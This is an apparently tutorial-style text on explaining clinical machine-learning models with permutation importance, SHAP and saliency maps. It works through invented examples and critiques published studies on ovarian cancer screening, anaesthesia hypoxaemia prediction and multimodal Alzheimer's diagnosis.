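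Like models A and B, many models can predict about equally well while relying on different variables. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest importance that a variable has among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a set margin of a reference model. Analysts can discard the variable with little loss of accuracy if even its highest importance is low, whereas a high minimum means that every good model of that type relies on it. They give methods for computing this range for some simpler types of model, but computing it for neural networks remains an open problem.

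### Impossible patients

Shuffling can create patients who could not exist. If a patient with a blood pressure of 180/100 receives the systolic value of someone in shock, the new reading may be 85/100, with the systolic below the diastolic. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's output could be almost anything. The drop in accuracy then reflects both how much the model uses systolic pressure and how it behaves on impossible readings.

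Intensive-care records contain many such dependencies. *Predicting readmission rates in critically ill heart failure patients* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used data that include systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, along with height, weight and body mass index. Shuffling weight alone produces patients whose body mass index contradicts their height and weight, and it leaves much of the information about weight in the other two variables. Before fitting their models, the researchers removed most variables that correlated above 0.6 with another. This reduces both problems, but a high score for a variable they kept may partly reflect one they removed.

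Grouped permutation keeps systolic and diastolic pressure consistent with each other, but the pair can still be inconsistent with mean pressure if that is left out of the group. Conditional permutation avoids most impossible combinations if the analyst matches patients on the right variables. Refitting the model without the variable avoids them all because it doesn't alter any patient's values.

### The ovarian cancer model

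Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi used data from a US screening trial in which 518 of 78,209 women had ovarian cancer. They kept all 518 cases and an equal number of randomly chosen controls, and set aside 208 of these women for testing. Their best model was 76% accurate on the test set.

The paper describes two versions of permutation importance. One uses a single fitted model, and the other averages the scores over cross-validation folds, each of which uses a different part of the data as the test set. The paper prints one ranking but doesn't say which version produced it. The ranking probably comes from the single fitted model, because the scores are all whole multiples of 1/2,080, as they would be if accuracy were the metric and 208 patients were shuffled ten times.

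| Variable | Mean drop in accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal history of ovarian cancer, first questionnaire | 0.121 | 0.018 |
| Age at entry, first questionnaire | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Timing of the first questionnaire | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Timing of the second questionnaire | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Personal history of ovarian cancer, second questionnaire | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Third CA-125 result | 0.009 | 0.007 |
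| "Sisters" | −0.009 | 0.015 |

The top variable's importance corresponds to about 25 of the 208 women, and the next variable's to about five. Scikit-learn's rule of two standard deviations would keep only the top variable and the timing of the second questionnaire on the list.

The abstract counts CA-125, a blood marker used in ovarian cancer screening, among the strongest predictors, but this ranking gives little support for that. The best of the three CA-125 results scored 0.009, no further from zero than the negative score for "sisters". The ranking doesn't show that CA-125 is useless either. When one CA-125 result is shuffled, the model can still use the other two, and the same problem affects its five versions of age. Many of the CA-125 values may also carry no information, because women in the trial's control arm did not get the yearly test and the researchers filled in missing results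 with the median. Shuffling the three results as a group would stop them from substituting for each other, but it wouldn't fix the missing data.

The paper's discussion treats the top variable as a sign that questionnaire responses are informative, but its table defines that variable as a personal history of ovarian, fallopian tube or primary peritoneal cancer before entry to the questionnaire analysis. Women completed the questionnaire after joining the trial. If a woman's cancer was diagnosed between those two points, her "history" may be the cancer that the model is supposed to predict.

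The researchers removed eight variables that revealed the outcome, such as survival status, but kept this one because it preceded the questionnaire entry. It could still have come after the diagnosis. They were also reassured that SHAP ranked the same variable first, but both methods describe the same model and would rank a leaked answer at the top. Comparing each woman's diagnosis date with her questionnaire date would show whether the variable could have come after the diagnosis, and refitting the model without the two history variables would show how much of the 76% accuracy remains.

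## How to compute and read SHAP values

Unlike permutation importance, SHAP can explain why a particular patient received a high score, because it divides that patient's prediction among the inputs. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how a team could share its earnings according to what each player contributes.

### The Shapley value

Let v(S) be what a group S of the players would earn without the others. If the players join one at a time, each newcomer changes the total by an amount that can depend on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all the orders in which the players could join:

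φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that does not include player i. The total number of players is n, and the number in S is |S|. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the conditions that only this way of sharing satisfies:

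- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to any group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team plays two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The players are now the patient's inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. They prove that, among explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction. A missing input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other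 inputs are known, its number doesn't fall.

The proof doesn't specify what v should be. Most models can't run on an incomplete patient record, so whoever computes SHAP values has to decide what replaces the missing inputs.

### One patient and two baselines

An invented model shows how much that decision matters. It estimates risk from two yes-or-no signs, raised lactate (L) and low blood pressure (H):

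risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10H + 0.20LH

The last term adds risk only when a patient has both signs. A patient with both has a risk of 0.60. An analyst could compare her with a patient who has neither sign, or with a population in which each sign occurs independently in half the patients.

| | Baseline: a patient with neither sign | Baseline: the population |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, nothing known | 0.10 | 0.30 |
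| Expected risk, only L known | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Expected risk, only H known | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Risk, both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SHAP value of L | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| SHAP value of H | 0.20 | 0.125 |

When the baseline is the patient with neither sign, lactate raises the predicted risk by 0.20 if it is added first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and by 0.40 if it is added after blood pressure (from 0.20 to 0.60). Its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. Blood pressure raises the risk by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added after lactate, so its SHAP value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the difference between the predicted risk of 0.60 and the baseline of 0.10. When the baseline is the population, whose average risk is 0.30, the values sum to only 0.30.

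The two columns use the same model and patient but different baselines. Both sets of values are correct, but one explains why her risk is higher than a well patient's and the other why it is higher than average. A reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which difference the values explain.

The values also don't show how the two signs interact. Compared with the patient who has neither sign, SHAP splits the extra 0.20 for having both signs equally between them. A model without that interaction term, risk = 0.10 + 0.30L + 0.20H, would give this patient the same risk and the same SHAP values, but it would give a patient with raised lactate alone a risk of 0.40 instead of 0.30. SHAP allows for interactions but divides them among the inputs, so the reader can't see them in one patient's values. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore describe SHAP loosely when they write that it assumes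 inputs contribute independently to predictions.

### Inputs that carry the same information

SHAP can fill in missing inputs in two main ways. Interventional SHAP takes them from the baseline patients, whatever the known inputs are. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the known inputs. The two agree when the inputs are independent of each other, as in the last example, but clinical measurements rarely are.

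Suppose a table holds two copies of one laboratory value, a and b. Each is 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.5, and they always match. One model computes 0.3a + 0.3b and another computes 0.6a, so they make the same prediction for every real patient. For a patient with a = b = 1, the SHAP values are:

| Model | Interventional SHAP for a and b | Conditional SHAP for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3a + 0.3b | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.15 |
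| 0.6a | 0.30 and 0 | 0.15 and 0.15 |

The average prediction is 0.3 and this patient's is 0.6. In the second model, interventional SHAP gives b a value of zero because changing b alone never changes the output. Under conditional SHAP, knowing that b is 1 also tells us that a is 1, because the two features are copies. Whichever is added first therefore raises the expected output from 0.3 to 0.6, and the other adds nothing.

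Researchers disagree about which behaviour is better. Kumar and colleagues cite Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit an input the model doesn't use, and Adler and colleagues, who want to detect a model that uses a proxy for a sensitive characteristic. The choice can depend on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the analyser that supplies b broke down needs the interventional version. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions carry information about a patient's ethnicity, which isn't a model input, could add ethnicity to the explanation and use the conditional version.

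Each version also has a drawback. Interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible patients, such as one with a = 1 and b = 0, just as shuffling a column does. Conditional SHAP needs an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, and its results depend on which inputs are included.

Kumar and colleagues prove this last point with a duplicated input. If the two-sign patient's table gains a second, identical lactate column, conditional SHAP against the same population gives low blood pressure 0.133 and each lactate column 0.083. Blood pressure moves from second place to first, although no prediction has changed. The two lactate columns total 0.167, slightly less than the 0.175 for the original single column. Treating both columns as a single player restores the original values, so it makes sense to group overlapping measurements before computing SHAP values.

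### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every possible set of inputs. The Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs, which form about 4.2 million sets. With a baseline of 100 patients, explaining one result would take about 420 million runs of the model. The three best-known algorithms avoid this in different ways.

KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the SHAP values. With M inputs, a set of size s gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M,s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M,s) is the number of sets of that size. Sets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs therefore get the largest weights.

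With only two inputs, you can do the regression by hand. Relative to the population baseline, lactate alone raises the expected risk by 0.15 and blood pressure alone by 0.10, but the two coefficients must sum to 0.30. The weights are equal, so the regression adds half of the remaining 0.05 to each, giving 0.175 for lactate and 0.125 for blood pressure, as before.

Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than an older sampling method to reach similar accuracy. KernelSHAP is still slow for large models, and its values vary slightly with the random sample of sets. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP simplifies the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent. Kumar and colleagues point out that it therefore approximates the interventional version.

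TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees, whose branches it uses to avoid going through every set of inputs. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, a paper on automated vehicles, gives formulas for how the number of steps grows with and without this shortcut. For 100 trees with six levels of branching, up to 64 leaves each and 22 inputs, the formulas give about 27 billion steps without it and 230,000 with it. These figures indicate scale and do not predict running times.

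That speed makes TreeSHAP common in clinical research. *Multi-horizon machine learning for population-level hypertension risk stratification in the UK Biobank*, for example, used it to pick the 15 inputs that contributed most to each prediction task, and describes the values as exact, which here means free of sampling error. The analyst still has to choose between interventional and conditional TreeSHAP. The conditional version estimates how inputs vary together from the number of training patients in each branch, so it always assigns 0 to an input that the trees never use. For a tree version of the model 0.6a, it would return 0.30 and 0 instead of the 0.15 and 0.15 required by the definition of conditional SHAP.

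DeepSHAP explains neural networks and needs access to their internals. It computes SHAP values for small components of the network, where the calculation is easy, and combines them from the output back to the inputs. It assumes that the inputs are independent and approximates the way the components combine as linear. It is much faster than KernelSHAP on a large network, but its result is an approximation that no amount of computing time would make exact.

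### Force, waterfall and summary plots

A force plot shows one prediction as a bar. For the patient with both signs, the plot starts at 0.30 when the population is the baseline. Lactate pushes the bar right by 0.175 and blood pressure by 0.125, so it ends at 0.60. Inputs that lower the risk push it left. A waterfall plot shows the same numbers with one row per input, which is easier to read when there are many inputs.

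Padmanabhan and colleagues give a waterfall plot for a patient in a heart disease dataset. The largest bars are chest pain type at −0.15 and the slope of the ST segment, part of the heart tracing, at +0.14. All the values sum to −0.19, which the paper describes as a predicted risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Those two figures imply an average of about 0.53 and a prediction of about 0.34, so the patient's risk is low only relative to a group whose average risk is over one in two. The average prediction, which is the starting point for SHAP values, can also match no real patient. In the example with two copies of a laboratory value, the average is 0.3, but every patient scores either 0 or 0.6.

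It helps to check the scale before reading the bars. Many programs report SHAP values in log-odds, where contributions add up more naturally than in probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For the patient above, compared with a patient with neither sign, the log-odds values are 1.57 for lactate and 1.03 for blood pressure. These multiply the odds by 4.8 and 2.8, raising them from 1:9 (a risk of 0.10) to 3:2 (a risk of 0.60). A reader could easily mistake a small log-odds value, such as 0.15, for 15 percentage points.

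A summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, puts many patients on one chart. Each input has a row and each dot is a patient. The dot's horizontal position gives the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value for that input was high or low. In the invented population, four kinds of patient are equally common:

| Patient | Risk | SHAP value of L | SHAP value of H |
|---|---|---|---|
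| Both signs | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Raised lactate only | 0.30 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.20 | −0.175 | 0.075 |
| Neither sign | 0.10 | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the lactate row of the plot, patients with raised lactate would lie to the right of zero and the others to the left. The patients with raised lactate would be spread out, because lactate affects the prediction more when blood pressure is low. A spread among dots of the same colour can thus show an interaction that is not visible in one patient's plot.

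Each column averages zero because its positive and negative values cancel out. Analysts therefore average the absolute values to get a global ranking, which here puts lactate first. This ranking favours common findings. In a linear model, if a share p of patients have a yes-or-no sign with coefficient β, the sign's mean absolute SHAP value is 2p(1 − p)|β|. That is 0.5|β| for a sign that half of patients have, but about 0.06|β| for one that 3% have.

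In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy*, Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026) used mean absolute SHAP values to rank the inputs of two tree-based models on 429 patients. The rankings correlated at 0.71 and 0.77 with the order of the coefficients in a logistic regression, although the researchers caution that SHAP values and coefficients are not equivalent. Only 14 of the 429 patients had a family history of thyroid cancer. In a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value for family history would be about an eighth of that for a sign with the same coefficient that half the patients had, however large that coefficient was.

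SHAP measures how much an input moves the model's output, whether or not it moves the output toward the correct answer. Unlike permutation importance, a SHAP ranking does not use the patients' outcomes. If a model has memorized chance patterns in ward numbers, the ward number may have large SHAP values for new patients even though shuffling it would not reduce accuracy.

### Low blood oxygen during surgery

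One of the first clinical uses of this approach was Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen during anaesthesia. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described it in a 2017 preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, and the study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. They trained a tree-based model on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The model makes one prediction before surgery, and then repeatedly predicts whether the patient's oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes.

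The real-time model has 3,905 inputs, too many to show a doctor. The researchers grouped the inputs that came from the same measurement, such as the moving averages of oxygen saturation, and computed one Shapley value per group. They used 20 typical records as the baseline instead of the whole dataset, which let them explain a prediction in less than five seconds. In their example, the patient's odds of low oxygen were 2.4 times normal. High body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2.

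To test the system, the researchers replayed recorded surgeries to five anaesthesiologists, with 198 cases for the prediction before surgery and 523 for the five-minute prediction. Each doctor saw Prescience's risk estimate and explanation for about half the cases and worked without them for the rest. The results, as AUC, were:

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
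|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly predicted better with the system, but the study can't show that the explanations helped, because no doctor saw the risk estimate without its explanation. The estimate alone might have produced the whole gain. This is plausible because doctors who copied the model's number would have done better than these doctors did, as the last column shows. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that when the doctors moved away from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

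The preprint also estimates that the system could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. That figure assumes doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes and that the results from replayed cases carry over to real operating rooms. When the study came out, the University of Washington (2018), where the team worked, said Prescience wasn't quite ready for operating rooms.

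### Objections to the method

Impossibility theorems limit many attribution methods, but several objections apply to Shapley values in particular. One is that additivity suits models that add up separate effects but is harder to defend for other models. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. SHAP gives each input an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. Yet raising the first input by 1 increases the output only to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 increases it to 11.

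The equal split is a reasonable way to assign credit, because the output would be zero if either input were at its average. But it doesn't show which input the output is most sensitive to, and a reader with that question sees the same plot as one asking about credit. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP plots show but used them anyway to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

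Huang and Marques-Silva object that SHAP can credit inputs that had no bearing on a decision. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal rule, which is a set of the patient's values that guarantees the output but would not if any value were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant input can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can even rank above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

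A small invented alarm shows both of the first two effects. It follows test P in patients over 65 and test Q in everyone else. In the baseline population, half the patients are over 65, half are positive on each test, and the three inputs are independent. The alarm goes off for both of the following patients, who are over 65:

| Patient over 65 | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of P | SHAP value of Q |
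|---|---|---|---|
| P positive, Q negative | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| P positive, Q positive | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

For the patient with a negative Q, the only minimal rule is "over 65 and P positive", so test Q is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is −0.125. For the patient with two positive tests, that rule still holds, so age is relevant, yet its SHAP value is exactly zero. This is because learning that the patient is over 65 makes the alarm certain if only P is known but less likely if only Q is known, and the two effects cancel out.

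In this population, a negative Q makes the alarm less likely for someone who doesn't yet know the patient's age, and −0.125 reflects that. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) therefore goes too far in concluding that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". It also suggests that some sets of inputs should not count in the average, but minimal rules and SHAP are used to answer different questions. The proofs show that such cases exist but not how often they arise in clinical models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves their frequency to further research. Still, a doctor would be mistaken to read the −0.125 as evidence that test Q affected this patient's alarm. To find out whether it did, she would have to change Q and run the model again.

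SHAP explanations can also be deliberately manipulated. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated against people on realistic data but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that KernelSHAP feeds to a model, so the explanations made the models look fair. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The attack has to be deliberate, so it matters little when a hospital explains its own model and more when a vendor supplies both the model and the plots. A buyer can guard against it by comparing the model's predictions and errors across groups of real patients.

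### Causes and treatment targets

In medicine, the most consequential misreading of a large SHAP value is to treat it as a reason to change that input. An input can be modifiable and contribute heavily to a prediction without causing the outcome. Wang, Song and Wang's 2026 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, nevertheless credits SHAP with "identifying modifiable intraoperative targets". The Prescience preprint similarly argues that many episodes of low oxygen may be preventable because drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control account for 20% of the model's risk prediction.

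A SHAP value doesn't show how the model's output would respond to a change. For the patient with raised lactate and low blood pressure, setting lactate to normal lowers the predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.20. This 0.40 drop differs from both of lactate's SHAP values (0.30 and 0.175) because each averages lactate's effect over different starting points.

The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead readers about how the score would change if a feature were removed. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them and 2 for a patient with both. Fever and cough each get a SHAP value of +1 for the patient with both, when the baseline is the patient with neither. Treating only the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, even though fever's SHAP value is positive.

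Even when a SHAP value correctly shows which way a feature moved the model's prediction, changing that feature may not change the patient's risk in the same way. Sarpong and Commey explain that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often. This also applies to "interventional" SHAP, which intervenes on the model's inputs, not on the patient. For example, Prescience predicts more risk when a patient breathes out less carbon dioxide. Lundberg and colleagues say this may reflect chronic lung disease or overly fast ventilation. Slowing the ventilator might return the reading to normal in both cases, but it would not treat the lung disease.

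Treatment can also distort what a model learns, as when aggressive care made the patients with asthma look low-risk. Prescience predicts what happens under usual care, so a sign that reliably prompts anaesthesiologists to step in may lower the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues hope the explanations will help doctors notice when a prediction depends on their own actions.

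## How to combine saliency maps with feature importance in one clinical model

When a model uses both a scan and a table of clinical variables, each method covers a different part of its prediction. A saliency map highlights a place in one patient's image, permutation importance measures a variable's effect on performance across a cohort, and SHAP gives the direction and size of each named variable's contribution for one patient. Combined well, they could show a doctor that a patient's score is high mainly because of a poor memory test, with a small contribution from the temporal lobe on the scan. If they are combined carelessly, the doctor sees two unrelated pictures side by side.

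### An Alzheimer's model that reads scans and test scores

Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, trained networks to classify people as cognitively normal or as having mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or Alzheimer's disease. They built the models on 6,479 records from ADNI, a multisite research cohort, and kept 1,703 records from another cohort, OASIS-3, for testing only. Each record pairs a 3D MRI scan of the brain with seven variables: age, sex, education, number of copies of the APOE4 gene variant, and three cognitive test scores, including the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking.

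One part of the network turns the scan into 128 numbers, and another turns the seven variables into 64. The simpler fused model joins the two lists end to end (concatenation) and classifies the result. The other uses cross-attention, which the paper describes as letting the scan determine how much weight a patient's clinical data get. But the clinical data enter this step as a single item, and attention always gives a single item a weight of 1, whatever the scan shows. The step therefore amounts to adding the two inputs after some rescaling, and the attention weights give no information about how important the clinical data are.

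| AUC for the three-way diagnosis | ADNI test set | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables only | 0.879 | 0.798 |
| Scan only | 0.764 | 0.910 |
| Both, by concatenation | 0.850 | 0.909 |
| Both, by cross-attention | 0.855 | 0.874 |

On ADNI, adding the scan to the clinical variables did not improve the three-way diagnosis. It may have helped separate MCI from Alzheimer's disease, where cross-attention scored 0.861 and the clinical variables alone scored 0.837, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

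On OASIS-3 the scan-only model performed best, and Brima and colleagues conclude that the value of each modality depends on the task and the cohort. I would be careful with the scan-only model's apparent advantage, though.

The scan-only model classified 80.5% of the OASIS-3 records correctly, but a model that called everyone cognitively normal would have scored 77.7%, because that is the share of records from cognitively normal people. Versions of the scan-only model trained to separate two groups at a time reached AUCs of only 0.876, 0.671 and 0.567 on the same cohort, which is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 0.910 for all three groups.

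### A map for the image and SHAP for the table

A common approach, and the one Brima and colleagues took, is to explain each branch of the network with its own method:

1. Choose one patient and one class, such as Alzheimer's disease, and explain that class's score throughout.
2. Hold the clinical variables at the patient's values and compute a saliency map for the scan.
3. Hold the scan fixed and compute SHAP values for the clinical variables against a stated group of baseline patients.
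4. Show the two together, with the class, its probability and the baseline.

This takes little extra work and gives the clinician both a place on the scan and a list of named variables. It doesn't show how much the scan mattered compared with the tabular data. In the Alzheimer's study, the SHAP values for MMSE reach about 7. A probability can't change by more than 1, so these values must be on the scale of the network's raw scores. The software rescaled the saliency maps separately, so a bright red temporal lobe and a SHAP value of 7 for MMSE have no common unit.

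Holding the scan fixed also hides its contribution. Suppose a fused model gives a patient a 0.70 probability of Alzheimer's disease. With her scan and other people's clinical values, it gives 0.55 on average, and with other people's scans and values it gives 0.30. The SHAP values for her clinical variables add up to 0.15, the step from 0.55 to 0.70. The plot starts at 0.55, so it doesn't show the scan's effect, which is the step from 0.30 to 0.55.

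In both cohorts, MMSE had the largest influence of the seven variables, and SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the variables almost identically. The order of the other variables within each diagnosis changed between cohorts. Explanations for individual patients changed more. For the three ADNI patients in the paper's figures, the scan-only model classified all three as normal. Both fused models correctly classified the patient with MCI and the one with Alzheimer's disease, but misclassified the normal person as having MCI. The two fused models produced different SHAP values, although they had received the same clinical data. Both also classified three OASIS-3 patients as having Alzheimer's disease, but only one of them had it.

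Some of this change is automatic because the SHAP plots explain whichever class the model predicted. When the prediction switches from normal to MCI, the plot explains a different score. Explaining the same class for every model would show whether the features' contributions had changed or only the predicted class.

Brima and colleagues acknowledge that they compared maps only on example patients and did not measure how similar the maps were across a whole cohort. They also can't attribute the changes to any one difference between the cohorts, which vary in recruitment, scanners and mix of diagnoses. Their most important caveat is that MMSE is close to the diagnosis itself. The seven variables alone separated normal people from Alzheimer's patients with an AUC of 0.999, as one might expect if doctors had used similar tests to make the diagnosis. A high SHAP value for MMSE may therefore mean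 that the model has partly reconstructed how doctors made the diagnosis. Brima and colleagues recommend removing such variables and testing again.

### When the two explanations belong to different models

A saliency map and a SHAP plot explain the same decision only if a single model made it. *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 clinical studies. In 39, the model learned a representation of each modality and then combined the representations, as the Alzheimer's networks do. Nine used late fusion, which trains a separate model for each modality and combines their predictions.

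Late fusion is easy to explain if the rule for combining the predictions is known. Suppose the final score is the average of an image model's score and a table model's score. The image model gives the patient 0.80, compared with its usual 0.30, and the table model gives 0.50, compared with its usual 0.40. The image adds half of its 0.50 difference, or 0.25, to the final score, and the table adds half of its 0.10 difference, or 0.05. Halving the table model's SHAP values puts them on the same scale as the final score.

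Without such a rule, there is no joint decision to explain. Tomasson and Westerkull (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, trained separate survival models for lymphoma on clinical data and on PET scans. Explanations of these models can show what each model learned, but not how a doctor or a program should weigh one against the other. Brima and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier Alzheimer's study that showed Grad-CAM and SHAP results from separately trained classifiers.

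In a breast cancer study, *Multimodal Fusion of Histopathology Images and Electronic Health Records*, Khandelwal, Ansari and Aslam (2026) combined microscope images from one public dataset with hospital records from another, MIMIC-IV. They state in the limitations section that the two are not paired at the patient level, so the images and records come from different people. Yet in the discussion they present a Grad-CAM map and a SHAP plot as a joint explanation of one patient's prediction.

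The fused model classifies small image patches as dividing cells, tumour nuclei or non-tumour nuclei, and each patch is paired with a different person's record. The SHAP plots come from a separate model, which used only the records and had a different task. An explanation of the fused model could at most describe how it responds to these artificial combinations of inputs. That might help a programmer check that both branches work, but it can't show how a woman's history changes the meaning of her biopsy.

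The performance results aren't good evidence that the records helped, either. For dividing cells, the AUC rose from 0.927 with images alone to 0.994 with both inputs, and Khandelwal and colleagues report better recall. But by their own counts, the fused model recognised 8% of patches with dividing cells (31 of 390), while the image model recognised 46% (163 of 354). AUC depends only on ranking, so it can rise while the model's final choices get worse. The records held no information about the cells unless they were paired with images according to the labels, in which case they leaked the answer.

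### Scoring whole modalities on one scale

To compare the contributions of a scan and tabular data, an analyst can treat each as one player in a Shapley calculation. With two players, the calculation requires only four numbers: the performance with neither modality, with each one alone, and with both. The first is an AUC of 0.5, which is chance, and the other three are in the ADNI results, with concatenation as the fused model.

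| | Gain from the scan | Gain from the clinical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scan first | 0.764 − 0.500 = 0.264 | 0.850 − 0.764 = 0.086 |
| Add the variables first | 0.850 − 0.879 = −0.029 | 0.879 − 0.500 = 0.379 |
| Average | 0.1175 | 0.2325 |

The two averages add up to 0.35, the fused model's gain over chance. The same calculation for OASIS-3 gives about 0.26 for the scan and 0.15 for the variables, which reverses the order.

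This calculation uses separately trained models and does not come from the paper. It describes how much information about the diagnosis such networks can extract from each kind of data, not what the fused model uses. It also gives the scan a positive share, although adding the scan to the variables lowered the AUC by 0.029. That change in AUC is the relevant figure for a clinic that already has the test scores and wants to know whether a scan would improve this model's diagnosis.

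To find out what the fused model uses, an analyst has to keep the model fixed and disrupt its inputs. The analyst can shuffle whole scans between patients, which is grouped permutation importance with the entire image as the group, and then shuffle whole rows of the table. Suppose a fused model has an AUC of 0.85 on intact records, 0.80 with shuffled scans, 0.60 with shuffled tables and 0.50 with both shuffled. The permutation importances are 0.05 for the scan and 0.25 for the table. The Shapley values from the same four AUCs are 0.075 and 0.275, which again add up to 0.35. So a model with the same overall AUC as the one in the ADNI calculation could rely on the scan much less than 0.1175 suggests.

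The modality that most influences a fused model may not be the one that predicts best alone. Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, although their models use no images. They used SHAP to compare, on one scale, the influence of four modalities on their fused models: diagnoses and demographics, laboratory results, medications, and clinical notes. In prostate cancer, medications had the largest overall influence on the fused model. Yet a model that used only medications had an AUC of 0.614, the lowest of the four single-modality models, while one that used only notes reached 0.791.

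Shuffling whole scans between patients has the same weaknesses as shuffling columns. It may pair a 60-year-old's scan with an 85-year-old's record, and a low MMSE score may make up for the information about brain shrinkage that the shuffle removed.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh used four types of MRI image of the same brain as modalities. They set every value in a missing modality to zero, instead of shuffling the values, and measured the fused model's accuracy. In an earlier version of the work, *One Map Does Not Fit All* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2021), they also tried filling in values from tissue outside the tumour, and the Shapley values kept the same ranking and magnitude. That is reassuring for their model, but a blank scan could affect another network very differently, so the check is worth repeating there.

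The method also works for one patient, using the model's output instead of its accuracy. For the woman whose probability was 0.70, suppose the model gives 0.50 on average with her clinical values and other people's scans. Her scan adds 0.25 to the output if it is included first and 0.20 if it is included second, so its contribution is the average, 0.225. Her clinical values add 0.20 if included first and 0.15 if included second, so their contribution is 0.175. The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between her probability and the baseline of 0.30. Her doctor can compare them, and use a saliency map to see where in the scan to look.

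### SHAP on image features without names

An analyst can also run SHAP on the numbers that a network extracts from an image. You, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* for a model that detects potentially cancerous mouth lesions. The model's inputs are a white-light photograph, a fluorescence image of the same spot and the answers to 23 yes-or-no questions about symptoms and habits. The team collected data from 667 people and reported an AUC of 0.952.

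Unlike the questions, the learned image features have no names, so a clinician can't use the information that feature 57 raised the risk by 0.03. Adding up the contributions of all of an image's features is more useful, since it gives that image's total contribution on the same scale as the questions. In one of the paper's examples, the white-light photograph lowered the predicted risk and the fluorescence image raised it. The questionnaire contributed least, but it was enough to make the model correctly predict a lesion. A doctor who sees such a conflict has a good reason to examine the mouth again.

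When pooling these values, it matters whether absolute values are taken before or after summing. If 64 learned image features each contribute 0.01 and another 64 each contribute −0.01, the image's total is zero, but the sum of the absolute values is 1.28. Ranking modalities by the second number can therefore favour one just because it has more features. To locate an influential learned feature in the image, the analyst can compute a gradient map with that feature as the target.

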